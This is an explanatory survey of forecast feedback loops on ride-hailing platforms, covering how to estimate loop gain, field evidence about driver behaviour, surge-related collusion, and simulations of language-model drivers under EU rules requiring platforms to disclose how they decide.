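*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a large recommendation system showed some users more recent content. Users in the control group also began to consume more recent content. Their algorithm had not changed, but it was learning from the other group's clicks. The experiment assigned whole countries to each version to limit users' influence on one another.

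This can make the worse algorithm win. Li and colleagues prove that it happens when an algorithm is worse because it explores too little, meaning that it sticks to whatever has worked so far. In a shared test, it benefits from the other algorithm's exploration without having to explore itself. For example, a forecaster that never sends drivers to zone B could learn about demand there from the other forecaster's records, but could not if it ran alone.

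One suggested way to check whether a test has picked the right winner is to track overall performance while gradually shifting traffic to it. If performance falls as the winner's share of traffic rises, the test has probably picked the wrong one.

Training each model only on its own records removes the problem but leaves each with less data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighted training instead. In *BAFF* (2026), Oh, Youn and colleagues tried another compromise at the advertising company Dable. When training the new model, they dropped records from the old one if the two models disagreed too much about which ad to show or how much to bid. In a live test, this kept business results closer to those of a model trained without interference than full sharing or full separation did. The best cutoffs depended on the setting, so another platform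 would have to find its own.

### Estimating the gain from three versions

A platform that cannot run an experiment may be able to estimate g from its retraining history. Hardt shows that three successive versions are enough if the response is linear and nothing else changes. Each retraining multiplies the last change in the forecast by g, so

g = (third forecast − second forecast) / (second forecast − first forecast).

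For forecasts of 50, 40 and 52, the gain is 12/(−10) = −1.2. The number of requests lost without dispatch is then 40 + 1.2 × 50 = 100, so the stable point is 100/2.2 = 45.5, as found earlier. If the gain varies between zones, the same calculation works for each zone separately.

The method requires no extra resources, but drift in the environment can easily distort its estimate. Suppose the number of requests lost without dispatch rises from 100 to 110 between the second and third versions. The third forecast becomes 62 and the estimate −2.2. If the number falls to 90 instead, the third forecast is 42 and the estimate is −0.2, so an unstable loop looks safe. Hardt shows that if either the underlying demand or people's response changes between rounds, the ratio no longer isolates the gain unless more is known about how they change.

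Random variation causes a less obvious error. Even without a loop, an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so the fitted forecast goes up and then down. If only chance moves the forecasts, the ratio centres on −0.5 even though g is zero. The estimate is useful only when the forecast has moved much further than chance would explain. If each monthly average has a random error of 2 requests, a change of 10 gives a standard error of about 0.3, while a change of 2 makes the estimate nearly useless.

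The loop also affects how certain the platform can be about the forecasts themselves. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) show that a random error in one version alters the data for the next, so errors accumulate over several rounds. For a single zone,

variance after retraining = g² × (variance before) + variance from the new sample.

With a gain of −0.8, the standard error eventually becomes 1.67 times the value calculated from the latest sample alone. A 95% confidence interval that ignores the inherited error would then include the true value only about 76% of the time. In a lending simulation with weak feedback, Gao and colleagues found that ignoring the inherited error made almost no difference.

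Deploying slightly shifted versions of the model alongside the current one gives an estimate of the response without assuming it is linear. The method needs one extra deployment per parameter, so it suits a model with five parameters better than one with thousands.

### Warning signs in monitoring data

Most platforms will not run these tests all the time. Some patterns in ordinary monitoring data suggest that a test is worth running, though each pattern can have other causes.

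| Pattern | How a loop could cause it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are too high after one retraining and too low after the next | The gain is negative | Whether the errors are larger than chance would explain |
| Swings follow the retraining schedule | Each new version changes what dispatch does | Whether the swings move when the retraining date moves |
| A zone's recorded demand fades as it receives fewer drivers | Missing drivers limit the trips recorded there | Whether app openings have fallen too, and whether trips recover when drivers return |
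| Errors grow as more drivers use the forecast | The gain rises with the number of users | How the gain changes at several levels of adoption |

In the zone with a gain of −1.2, the records differ from the forecasts by −10, +12, −14.4 and +17.3 requests over four rounds. Four errors can easily alternate in sign by chance, so a single zone is weak evidence of a loop. The same pattern in many zones, with errors growing by a similar proportion each time, is much harder to explain without a loop.

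Moving the retraining date is an easy way to tell whether a feedback loop or the calendar is causing monthly swings. If a platform retrains on the first of each month, swings could also come from payday or monthly travel passes. Retraining on the fifteenth in half its cities would shift the swings caused by the loop in those cities, but not those caused by the calendar.

Measuring the gain as adoption grows can show in advance when a loop will become unstable. In the earlier heatmap example, a platform that measured the gain with 50 readers could predict that the forecast would stop settling once there were 200 readers, and could change the design before then.

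Standard drift alarms may miss a loop. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested two such alarms on simulated self-fulfilling loops. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's errors increase, missed every loop because the loops did not increase the errors. ADWIN, which monitors the data for changes, detected all but the weakest loops when a model was driving them, but it cannot distinguish changes caused by a loop from ordinary drift.

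Their own detector can often make that distinction. It divides the cases into groups, gives neighbouring groups opposite predictions, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If a group grows whenever it receives a particular prediction, the prediction is probably the cause. In simulations, the detector usually worked despite ordinary drift, though false alarms occurred in up to 20% of runs. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraud. It also has to give some cases predictions known to be wrong, which may be unacceptable in a hospital even if it is acceptable for a heatmap.

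Gower-Winter and colleagues found that a loop becomes harder to detect as it approaches its stable point, because the data stop changing. A zone that has settled at 60 recorded trips, with 40 people still unserved, shows none of the patterns in the table. Sending extra drivers there for a few randomly chosen hours would reveal the missing demand.

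## Evidence from ride-hailing platforms with human drivers

Researchers have measured how forecasts affect what drivers do on a live platform. They have partial evidence that drivers' moves then affect the recorded data, but they have not publicly documented the full feedback loop.

### What drivers do when the map disappears

The best evidence on the first link comes from a technical fault that left some Uber drivers in ten major cities without the surge heatmap. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018) used this outage as a natural experiment. It applied difference-in-differences, which compares the change in behaviour among drivers who lost the map with the change over the same period among drivers who kept it. This cancels out anything that affects both groups alike, such as rain.

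Being able to see the map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. It drew them towards areas with higher surge prices and raised their revenue on surged trips by up to 70%.

The range of 10% to 60% can include both stable and unstable loops. Suppose a map forecasts that a zone will be short of 20 drivers, and 50 drivers choose to go there. If the map accounts for 10% of those choices, it brought 5 drivers, and the gain is −5/20 = −0.25. If it accounts for 60%, it brought 30 drivers, and the gain is −1.5, so a forecaster retrained on the remaining shortage would never settle. To calculate the loop gain from an outage, the platform therefore also needs to know how many drivers moved and how large a shortage they were responding to.

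Surge on Uber's map responds to an existing shortage, so the map is also not strictly a forecast. Drivers still have to treat it as one because they care about conditions when they arrive.

The 70% figure is the top of a range and covers only surged trips. Drivers with the map may also have taken some of those trips from drivers without it, in which case drivers as a whole gained less. The economist Juan Camilo Castillo studied Uber in Houston and estimated that surge pricing benefits riders but leaves drivers as a group slightly worse off than uniform prices would (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?*, 2019). The two results are compatible because a driver can gain from seeing where fares are high even if drivers as a group would be better off with uniform prices.

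### Why drivers ignore a forecast or follow it too closely

Telling drivers where to go may not move enough of them, because moving takes time and fuel and other drivers may get there first. *Your Uber Is Arriving* (Guda and Subramanian, 2019) analyses this problem with a model of neighbouring zones and concludes, counterintuitively, that a platform may want to raise fares in a zone that already has too many drivers.

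Suppose zone A has 60 drivers and 40 riders, while zone B has 20 riders and no drivers. Fares are $10 in both zones, and driving from A to B costs $4. A driver who moves to B nets $6, but one who stays in A has a two-in-three chance of a $10 fare, worth $6.67 on average, so nobody moves. If the platform raises the fare in A to $12 and only 20 riders there still want a car, staying is worth $4 on average. Drivers then leave until 40 remain in A and both choices are worth $6. The 20 who left serve the riders in B, and total fares rise from $400 to $440.

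The surge in A can also make the forecast believable. A platform that earns commission on every trip has a reason to exaggerate demand in B, since drivers bear the loss from a wasted journey. But if B had no riders waiting, raising the fare in A would cut total fares from $400 to $240. Drivers who see the platform give up trips in A can therefore infer that it needs them in B. Guda and Subramanian find that in other cases, a surge in the zone with spare drivers is useful because it keeps too many of them from leaving.

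This policy would also distort the trip records. Completed trips in A would fall from 40 to 20, although just as many people there would have taken a ride at the normal fare. A forecaster trained on those trips would halve its forecast for A because of a shortage in B.

*Ride-Hailing Networks with Strategic Drivers* (Afèche, Liu and Maglaras, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with fares held fixed. In its model, drivers who choose for themselves spend too much time idle in the quiet location. The platform may do best by rejecting some riders there, even when drivers are available, to push drivers towards the busy location. The paper's data on Manhattan taxis suggest that drivers usually have time to benefit from such moves, because trips between the areas examined took 10 to 15 minutes while the imbalances lasted a couple of hours.

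These models assume that drivers calculate well. *Spatial Information Sharing on On-Demand Service Platforms* tested that assumption in a laboratory, with people playing drivers in two zones who could relocate to a third that was short of cars. The experiment compared three ways of sharing information:

- Everyone learns which zone has a shortage, which is common practice.
- Everyone learns the balance of supply and demand in every zone.
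- Only drivers close to the shortage learn about it.

In theory, the platform should have served the most customers in this setting with the first method and the fewest with the third. In practice, participants given the first kind of information relocated too often and left their own zones short of drivers, so the platform served fewer customers than predicted. With the other two methods, it served more than predicted and at least as many as with the first. The model explained the behaviour better when the researchers added loss aversion and decision errors, which simulated AI drivers may not share.

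Working drivers may learn not to over-follow a map. *Spatial Information Sharing on On-Demand Service Platforms* cites advice posts from 2016 and 2017 with titles telling drivers not to chase surges. The posts don't show how many drivers took the advice. If many did, the response to a map would weaken over the years, and a gain measured soon after launch would overstate the later gain.

### How much of the forecast to show

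If drivers over-follow a precise map, the platform could show them a vaguer one. Candogan and Wu (2023), in *Information Design for Spatial Resource Allocation*, work out when this pays. In their model the platform knows current demand and the drivers don't. The fare at each location is

p = s − βq,

where s is the size of the market there, q is the number of drivers, and β is how much each extra driver lowers the fare. Drivers go wherever they expect to earn most after commission and the cost of moving.

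In one example, a city centre has s = 100 and 60 drivers, a neighbouring suburb has s = 80 and 40 drivers, and β is 1. The fare is $40 in both places. Moving costs $3 and the commission is 25%, so drivers move only for a fare difference of more than $4. Demand in the centre then jumps by 20, which raises the fare there to $60. If the platform reveals this, 8 drivers move in, which lowers the fare in the centre to $52 and raises it in the suburb to $48. Total fares come to $5,072, compared with $5,200 if nobody had moved. The total is lower because the move reduces the fare for the 60 drivers already in the centre and raises it by the same amount for only the 32 who stay in the suburb.

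Suppose the centre's demand is equally likely to rise by 20 or fall by 12, and the map shows the same colour in both cases. Drivers then expect an average rise of 4, which is too little to make them move. Average revenue is $4,240, compared with $4,224 when the map shows which change occurred.

Candogan and Wu prove that when demand is uncertain at a single location, it is optimal under fairly general conditions for the platform to reveal very low and very high demand exactly and give drivers one common signal for everything in between. Where neighbouring markets are similar in size relative to the distance between them, the platform should always reveal demand. Vague signals also matter less when the commission is high, because drivers keep less of any fare difference and so have less reason to relocate for it.

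The rule maximises the platform's revenue, which may not be what riders want. If the fare formula also describes what riders are willing to pay, the 8 drivers who moved to the centre made riders $224 better off, more than the $128 of lost fares and the $24 the drivers spent on moving combined. In this example, hiding the jump in demand helps the platform but leaves the city worse off.

A vaguer map also changes how drivers respond to the forecast. A small change in the forecast is invisible to drivers if the map's colour stays the same, so the gain is zero. If the same small change crosses the boundary between two colours, it can send many drivers at once. Candogan and Wu study a single round in which the platform knows demand exactly, so their results don't cover the effects of retraining.

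As an alternative to vague information, *Information Design in Spatial Resource Competition* (2019) suggests that a platform might do better to inform only some of its drivers. The laboratory results for nearby drivers support this idea. Haferkamp, Ulmer and Ehmke (2024), in *Heatmap-Based Decision Support for Repositioning in Ride-Sharing Systems*, design heatmaps that account for where the fleet is expected to be. Pricing can also be a reason for openness. According to *Surge Pricing and Two-Sided Temporal Responses in Ride Hailing*, fares that start low and then rise generally work better than a short, sharp surge, but they require the platform to share information on supply and demand with drivers.

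### Shortages that drivers create

Drivers can also change the data on purpose. In 2019, news reports described drivers at Reagan National Airport in Washington switching off their apps together in the evening. The pricing algorithm raised fares in response to the apparent shortage, and the drivers then logged back in to collect the higher fares.

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, explain the incentive with a game between two drivers. On average D riders want a car, where D is between 1 and 2. If S drivers are online and S is less than D, the fare is

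base fare + maximum surge × (D − S)/D.

If one driver goes offline, the other is sure to get a rider at the higher fare, and the offline driver comes back to whatever demand is left. If both go offline, they come back to an even higher fare and split the riders equally. The table shows each driver's average earnings with a base fare of $20.

| Demand and maximum surge | Both stay online | Online while the other is off | Offline while the other is on | Both go offline | Result |
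|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1.5, $6 | $15.00 | $22.00 | $11.00 | $19.50 | Both stay online |
| D = 1.5, $15 | $15.00 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $26.25 | Depends on trust |
| D = 1.8, $15 | $18.00 | $26.67 | $21.33 | $31.50 | Both go offline |

In the first row, both drivers would earn more by going offline together, but each earns more by staying online whatever the other does. In the second row, a driver earns more by going offline only if the other does too. In the third row, a driver earns more by going offline whatever the other does, so the drivers don't need an agreement.

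A lower cap on surge may not solve the problem, though the table might suggest it would. Uber capped the surge at Reagan National after the reports, but prices still spiked to the cap in the evenings. Schröder and colleagues warned in their preprint that a cap can even backfire where riders are very sensitive to price. A large surge there would drive away the riders whom the offline drivers hope to serve, but a cap can keep the surge small enough that those riders stay.

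To look for the same pattern elsewhere, the researchers collected about 28 million Uber price estimates between 31 May and 25 June 2019. The estimates covered 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents, and 63 of the routes started at airports. The researchers separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from fast ones, which follow surge. They then looked for routes whose fast changes were as large and frequent as those at Reagan National, and found such routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai.

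The evidence that drivers coordinated is fairly strong at Reagan National, where reports of what drivers did agree with the prices. Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., the surge there also had no apparent correlation with the number of seats on arriving planes, although seats are only a rough measure of how many people want a car. Elsewhere the evidence is much weaker. The researchers could not see how many drivers were online, and they accept that confirming a shortage of this kind may require observing drivers directly. Repeated spikes could have another cause, such as a pricing algorithm that raises fares too far, loses riders, then cuts fares and brings them all back. A simulation with 160 drivers produced similar spikes, but its drivers followed a strategy designed to maximise their joint earnings, so it illustrates how coordination would affect prices without establishing that drivers in Warsaw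 coordinated.

Bai, Heese and Tripathy (2023) see growing evidence of such collusion. In *Hiding in plain sight*, they model a platform that anticipates it when setting prices and drivers' pay.

When drivers switch off their apps to raise fares, they also distort the data a forecaster might use. A count of drivers online at the airport and a record of surge levels would both show a shortage every evening. Uber's airport earnings model uses recent earnings as an input, so successful switch-offs could also raise its forecasts and attract more drivers to an airport that already had enough.

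### A collapse that needs no forecast

*Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) describes a feedback loop that can make a ride-hailing platform unstable even if the platform forecasts nothing. When demand is high and few drivers are idle, the nearest free car may be far away. Its driver takes longer to reach the rider, which leaves fewer cars free for the next request and makes the next pickup even longer. Drivers complete fewer trips and earn less, and some log off.

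The mechanism follows from counting drivers. Each one is idle, on the way to a rider, or carrying one, so

trips per minute = (drivers − idle drivers) / (trip time + pickup time).

Suppose 100 drivers serve 15-minute trips, and the average pickup time is 18 minutes divided by the square root of the number of idle drivers.

| Pickup time | Idle | On the way | Carrying a rider | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
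| 3 min | 36 | 11 | 53 | 213 |
| 5 min | 13 | 22 | 65 | 261 |
| 12.5 min | 2 | 45 | 53 | 214 |
| 25 min | 1 | 62 | 37 | 149 |

The same fleet can complete about 213 trips an hour whether pickups take three minutes or twelve. Beyond about five minutes, longer pickups mean fewer trips.

Castillo and colleagues derived a threshold below which a platform should fail abruptly, then checked it against Uber trips in Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. Below the threshold, pickup times, cancellations and the share of unserved customers all rose steeply. Higher fares at busy times prevent this collapse by reducing demand. A platform that had to charge one fare all week would need to set it near the top of the surge range, at the 92nd percentile in their main calibration. Castillo's colleague Knoepfle worked at Uber, which had an interest in defending surge pricing, but the paper does discuss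 alternatives, such as limiting how far away an assigned car can be. This also prevents the collapse, but riders then have to queue without knowing when a car will come.

*The Increasing Gap Dynamics in a General Spatial Matching Model* (Fielbaum, Cominetti and Correa, 2026) explains how the wild goose chase starts. If four idle cars are spaced 3 km apart on a 12 km ring road, a rider's average distance to the nearest car is 0.75 km. When a rider takes one of the cars, it leaves a 6 km gap, and the average distance rises to 1.125 km. The next rider has an even chance of appearing in that gap. A rider who does will take a car from one of its ends, widening it to 9 km unless another car becomes free inside it. In the simple ring model, the cars end up more unevenly spread than if they were placed at random, even when the platform assigns them optimally. Simulations with Manhattan data produced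 the same gaps, and the paper attributes the wild goose chase to them.

This is a positive feedback loop in the engineering sense, because a gap makes itself larger, although Fielbaum and colleagues call it negative. Moving idle cars into the gaps would counteract the loop, so forecast-based dispatch may prevent this kind of collapse more often than it causes one.

An engineer can distinguish swings caused by retraining from a wild goose chase by freezing the forecaster. The swings should stop, but a wild goose chase would continue, with pickup times rising within a single busy evening. The chase can still distort the training data. In the table, completed trips fall from 261 to 149 an hour when more people want a ride, so a forecaster trained on completed trips would treat the rise in demand as a fall.

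### Whether retraining has destabilised a real platform

There appears to be no public case in which a ride-hailing platform's forecasts became unstable because it retrained them on data that its own dispatch had changed. The conditions for this do exist. In slides from a talk, Uber (2018) describes continual, very detailed forecasts of demand and available drivers, alongside incentives for correcting future imbalances. According to one slide, even with a good forecast "it is not easy to know how to respond".

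The closest admission comes from food delivery. In *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization*, Feng, Liao and Xie (2026) write that whenever the incentive system Sajin described reached its targets for driver supply, it wrongly estimated that more drivers would bring no further benefit. In the company's ordinary records, higher pay would also have appeared to make deliveries worse, just as very high pay appeared to reduce driver hours.

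DoorDash also had two programs working against each other. One assigned deliveries and could save money by giving a driver several orders on the same trip, which made customers wait longer. The other responded to slow deliveries by paying for more drivers, which could cost more than the first program had saved. The company replaced the separate targets with a joint decision based on experiments, including one that paid some drivers a dollar more and others a dollar less. DoorDash reports faster deliveries at lower total cost. This is good evidence that a company's actions can bias its own models, but Feng and colleagues describe a persistent bias and wasted money and do not mention forecasts that oscillated or diverged.

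Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated part of this feedback loop in *Multistage Contextual Optimization for Vehicle Repositioning*. Each round of repositioning changes where the cars are, and those positions feed into the next forecast. Using New York ride-hailing data, they trained the forecaster on the results of the decisions it led to, including the effects on later rounds. This produced 7.7% to 9.1% more business benefit than training the same forecaster for accuracy. It also beat giving the dispatch program the true future demand, so a less accurate forecast can lead to better dispatch. But the simulated platform controls every car directly, and the study doesn't test what happens when a live platform retrains on its own records month after month.

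The lack of a public case is weak evidence that the problem is rare. A company that found its forecasts swinging would have little reason to announce it, and one that never tested for a loop could easily blame the swings on weather or holidays. Real loops may also be weaker than those in the worked examples. Many drivers ignore the map, and a platform with a limited incentive budget can respond to only part of any shortage it forecasts. Both keep the loop's gain small.

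## Evidence from simulated AI drivers who read the platform's rules

Human drivers often have to guess why a platform wants them to move. An AI assistant could read the platform's rules, compare them with the market data in the app, and choose whatever pays its driver best. Wang and Fielbaum simulated a city where each driver was a language model instructed to maximise its own net income. The platform hid its rules in some runs and let the drivers read them in others, as European law is about to require.

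### What platforms must tell their drivers

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is a European Union law on work that people find through apps. Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers the main parameters of its automated decisions, how much each one matters, and how a worker's behaviour affects them. The platform must explain the logic but doesn't have to publish formulas. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers also gain the right to have a person review significant decisions.

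All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so and reported that about half of the other 24 countries were still debating bills. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with those three in the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). In Germany, the chamber that represents the states was still asking the government for a draft bill a few weeks before the deadline (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). The simulation therefore previews a rule that most member states have yet to adopt.

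### Two ways of deciding where drivers should go

The simulated platform moves idle drivers by offering to pay them for driving to another zone. Wang and Fielbaum compared two policies for choosing these offers, both of which make a new plan every ten minutes in the city:

- **The reactive policy** counts the requests each zone has lost since the last plan and sends one driver for each of them, with as little driving as possible.
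- **The anticipatory policy** forecasts requests for the next half hour and sends a driver only where the expected commission is higher than the payment.

The reactive policy contains a crude forecast too, since it acts as if the next requests will fail where the last ones did.

Drivers can accept or decline offers and passengers, wait, or drive to another zone unpaid. They cannot log off, so they cannot reproduce the coordinated switch-offs reported at Reagan National Airport. At each decision, the model receives a description of current fares, idle drivers, recent requests and the driver's last half hour. When the platform's rules are disclosed, the description also explains them in six paragraphs of plain language.

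Whether or not they see the rules, all drivers in the city see how many requests to expect in each zone over the next hour. These figures come from the same averages that the anticipatory policy uses as its forecast. The experiment therefore varies what drivers know about the rules while giving them all the same demand forecast.

A small version of the simulation has three zones in a line and ten drivers, with commuters heading for the business district in the morning and home in the evening. The large version covers Manhattan, with 29 zones, 500 drivers and 52,461 requests sampled from the taxi records of a Wednesday in March 2016. Jev, a cheap language model from TypeSafe AI that gives a probability for each available option, made the drivers' decisions in both versions. Claude Haiku 5.5, a reasoning model from Anthropic that cost about 11 times as much per decision, was used only in the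 small version. Both models answered every question correctly in a multiple-choice test on the platform's rules.

### What disclosure changed

With the rules hidden, drivers in Manhattan declined about 80% of the platform's offers. With the rules disclosed, they declined about 25%.

| Policy | Rules | Offers accepted | Payments for moving, per driver | Unpaid moves per driver | Platform's daily profit |
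|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Hidden | 22% | $16.01 | 8.9 | $148,000 |
| Reactive | Disclosed | 75% | $22.88 | 7.9 | $142,600 |
| Anticipatory | Hidden | 19% | $4.15 | 7.8 | $151,000 |
| Anticipatory | Disclosed | 73% | $5.39 | 8.0 | $151,300 |

The reactive policy's profit fell by 3.7% when drivers could read the platform's rules. While the rules were hidden, drivers often turned down an offer and then drove where the platform wanted them anyway, without pay. About 930 unpaid moves a day matched the reactive plan. Once drivers knew the rules, they accepted payment for many of these moves. Payments to drivers rose by $3,400 a day, while commission fell by $2,000.

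The acceptance rate more than tripled, but drivers' movements changed much less. The paper's figures imply that roughly 2,000 moves a day, paid and unpaid, matched the reactive plan before disclosure and roughly 2,200 did after it. An engineer who estimated drivers' response to a plan from acceptance rates would therefore greatly overestimate the change in the loop gain.

The anticipatory policy makes fewer and cheaper offers, so disclosure added only about $600 to its payments, and commission rose by about $900. The resulting gain of $300 is too small to be meaningful, because daily profit differed by about $1,700 even among the benchmark runs in which every driver obeyed this policy.

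Wang and Fielbaum call the anticipatory result a "win-win-win", because drivers' income, platform profit and the share of requests served were each 10% to 12% higher than with obedient drivers. Part of that gain comes from a weak benchmark, since obedient drivers move only when the platform tells them to, and the anticipatory policy tells few of them to. With obedient drivers, the anticipatory policy served only 51.2% of requests, compared with 57.8% under the reactive policy. With AI drivers who knew the rules, the anticipatory policy earned 6.1% more profit than the reactive one, but it served slightly fewer requests and drivers earned 2.6% less.

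The loss under the reactive policy may also depend on the language model. In the small version, disclosure cut the reactive platform's profit with Jev drivers but raised it by almost half with Haiku drivers. When the rules were hidden, Haiku drivers made about 15 unpaid moves each and Jev drivers made 9. Profit under the reactive policy was highest at about 10 moves. Disclosure reduced unpaid moves for both models, which brought Haiku drivers closer to 10 and took Jev drivers further below it. Nobody has tested whether disclosure would also reduce the reactive platform's profit in a city full of Haiku drivers.

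It is also unclear which part of the text persuaded drivers to accept. The disclosed rules for the city include the statement that an offer always pays more than the drive costs. Drivers could have worked this out from the figures they were given, but the plain statement may have had more effect than the rest of the six paragraphs. Drivers might respond differently if a platform described the same policy in different words.

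### Paying drivers to arrive too late

Almost half of the reactive policy's extra payments came after 8 p.m. Many requests are lost during the evening peak, and the policy sends a paid driver for each one. By the time these drivers arrive, few new requests are appearing there.

A request lost just after one plan cannot affect the next for ten minutes. In the paper's sample prompt, driving 2.1 km to another zone then takes nine and a half minutes, so the driver may arrive about 20 minutes after the request failed, although the passenger would have waited no more than five. The trip can be useful only if someone else wants a ride in that zone, which is likely while demand is rising in the morning but less likely late in the evening. A driver who accepts an offer to move also cannot take passengers until the move ends, while one who moves unpaid can.

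Drivers who couldn't see the rules declined most of these late offers, which limited the waste. When the platform disclosed the rules, drivers accepted 120 to 220 offers an hour from 8 p.m., and payments reached about $2,000 an hour, while the anticipatory policy never paid more than about $400 an hour. Each extra dollar the reactive policy paid compared with the anticipatory one brought in 99 cents of extra commission when all drivers obeyed the platform, but one cent with AI drivers who knew the rules.

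### Moves that the plan leaves out

When drivers head for a zone without being paid to, the platform's calculations also leave them out of that zone's count. The reactive plan counts lost requests and available drivers, and it counts these drivers in whichever zone they are passing through. The shortage figure that sets fares and payments includes drivers on their way to a zone only if they have accepted an offer or are carrying a passenger there.

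Suppose a zone has just lost ten requests and has no idle drivers, but ten are already driving there unpaid. Under the reactive plan, the platform will still pay ten more to go. Twenty drivers will then arrive, though there may be fewer than ten new requests. Counting unpaid drivers at their destination would avoid this, much as adding each new task to the board improved Mitzenmacher's load balancing. But these drivers can change course or pick up a passenger on the way, so the platform would have to estimate how many will arrive.

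Wang and Fielbaum suggest this double counting as a possible cause of the evening waste but have not confirmed it. Few unpaid moves in the evening followed the same routes as the offers, but drivers from other zones could still have been heading for the same places. Comparing the destinations of the paid and unpaid moves would settle whether double counting was the cause.

### Measuring whether drivers moved together

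Drivers who run the same model and read the same forecast might herd. Wang and Fielbaum checked for this with a synchrony index. For drivers choosing at about the same time in the same zone, the index is the share who make the most popular move minus the share expected if they had chosen independently. If 33% of a group made the most popular move and independent choices would have put 10% on it, the index is 0.23.

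Over the whole day, disclosure raised the index from 0.016 to 0.043 under the reactive policy and from 0.021 to 0.048 under the anticipatory one, which are small values. At 8 p.m., however, the index reached about 0.19 and 0.23, compared with 0.09 under both policies when the rules were hidden. Part of that rise comes from how the index is calculated. It compares each hour with the whole day's mix of choices, so it is higher whenever drivers move more than usual, as they did in the evening. The anticipatory policy with disclosed rules had the most synchrony and also the highest profit.

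The second measure is the share of unpaid moves that went beyond the platform's plan. Disclosure raised it from 0.79 to 0.93 under the reactive policy and from 0.82 to 0.96 under the anticipatory one. Under the reactive policy, the increase mostly reflects a change in who gets paid rather than growing disobedience. Unpaid moves that matched the plan fell by about 650 a day because many became accepted offers, while moves beyond the plan rose by only about 150. Under the anticipatory policy, moves beyond the plan rose by about 600, which reflects a real change in behaviour.

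The simulation probably limited herding by giving drivers 29 zones to choose from, starting them in different places and having them make many of their choices at different times. But it also encouraged herding, because each driver always took the option to which Jev gave the highest probability. If Jev gave a 55% probability to staying and 45% to moving, every driver with that prompt stayed. If the choice had been drawn at random from those probabilities, nearly half of them would have moved.

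### Fleets in which only some drivers use AI

Wang and Fielbaum also simulated Manhattan with 100 or 250 AI drivers while the other drivers obeyed the platform. Under the reactive policy, AI drivers earned $6 to $21 a day more than they would have by obeying, while the obedient drivers lost about $3 to $7 each. The AI drivers' gain came largely from fares that the obedient drivers would otherwise have earned. Under the anticipatory policy, AI drivers gained $71 to $90 and the obedient drivers gained $2 to $10.

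The difference comes from how many passengers each policy leaves for drivers to find. An unpaid move led to 0.82 to 1.40 extra trips across the city under the anticipatory policy, but 0.13 to 0.27 under the reactive one. In the last hour of the day, about 40% of obedient drivers under the anticipatory policy had been waiting more than half an hour, often in quiet zones that an AI driver would have left. Real human drivers would leave some of those zones too, so an AI agent's advantage is probably smaller than in the simulation.

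The gain also shrinks as more drivers adopt AI. Under the anticipatory policy, the daily gain per AI driver fell from about $90 when 100 drivers used AI to between $51 and $56 when all 500 did. Disclosure cost the reactive platform $1,100 a day with 100 AI drivers, $2,500 with 250 and $5,400 with 500. Even under the anticipatory policy, disclosure with 250 AI drivers lowered the platform's profit by about $800 and each obedient driver's income by $7.

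### A forecast that never retrains

The study tests how drivers respond to a forecast and to the rules built on it, but not the whole feedback loop. The anticipatory policy's forecast is the average demand on seven days in early March 2016, and it stays the same whatever the drivers do. No later forecast uses the records that their moves produce.

Testing the loop would take more than adding retraining, because Wang and Fielbaum fixed the passengers' requests in advance. A forecaster retrained on all requests would be trained on the same demand however the drivers behaved. The test would also need passengers who respond to fares and waiting, or a forecaster trained on completed trips or lost requests, which drivers' moves can change. The 2016 taxi records are also censored, since they contain only completed trips.

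The agents also have no memory beyond the recent history in the prompt, so they cannot learn over several weeks to distrust a forecast, or discover a joint strategy for raising fares.

### Other AI agents that share a signal

The closest comparison is a road experiment in which herding was severe. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. All used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Travel time on a road was 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of agents using it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. The agents received one of four daily messages:

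| Message | Median travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers would follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, almost every agent switched roads each morning, so the crowd moved back and forth. With a message warning of a rush to the empty road, about 96% stayed on one road because they expected the other to fill up, and the predicted rush didn't happen. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the busy road took 95 minutes and would have taken 26 if it alone had switched, yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of an extended run. This is also a test of a fixed forecast, because the warning never changed in response to the results. A forecaster that learned from the outcomes would soon have stopped predicting a rush to the empty road.

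The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to travel times for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering cut travel times under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even when they received the tip without the warning. All the prompts included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

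Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game and averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced out. In groups of 15 AI agents and five people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. In the Manhattan simulation, by contrast, AI drivers did better than the drivers around them. Unlike the human players, Wang and Fielbaum's obedient drivers could not adapt to the agents' mistakes.

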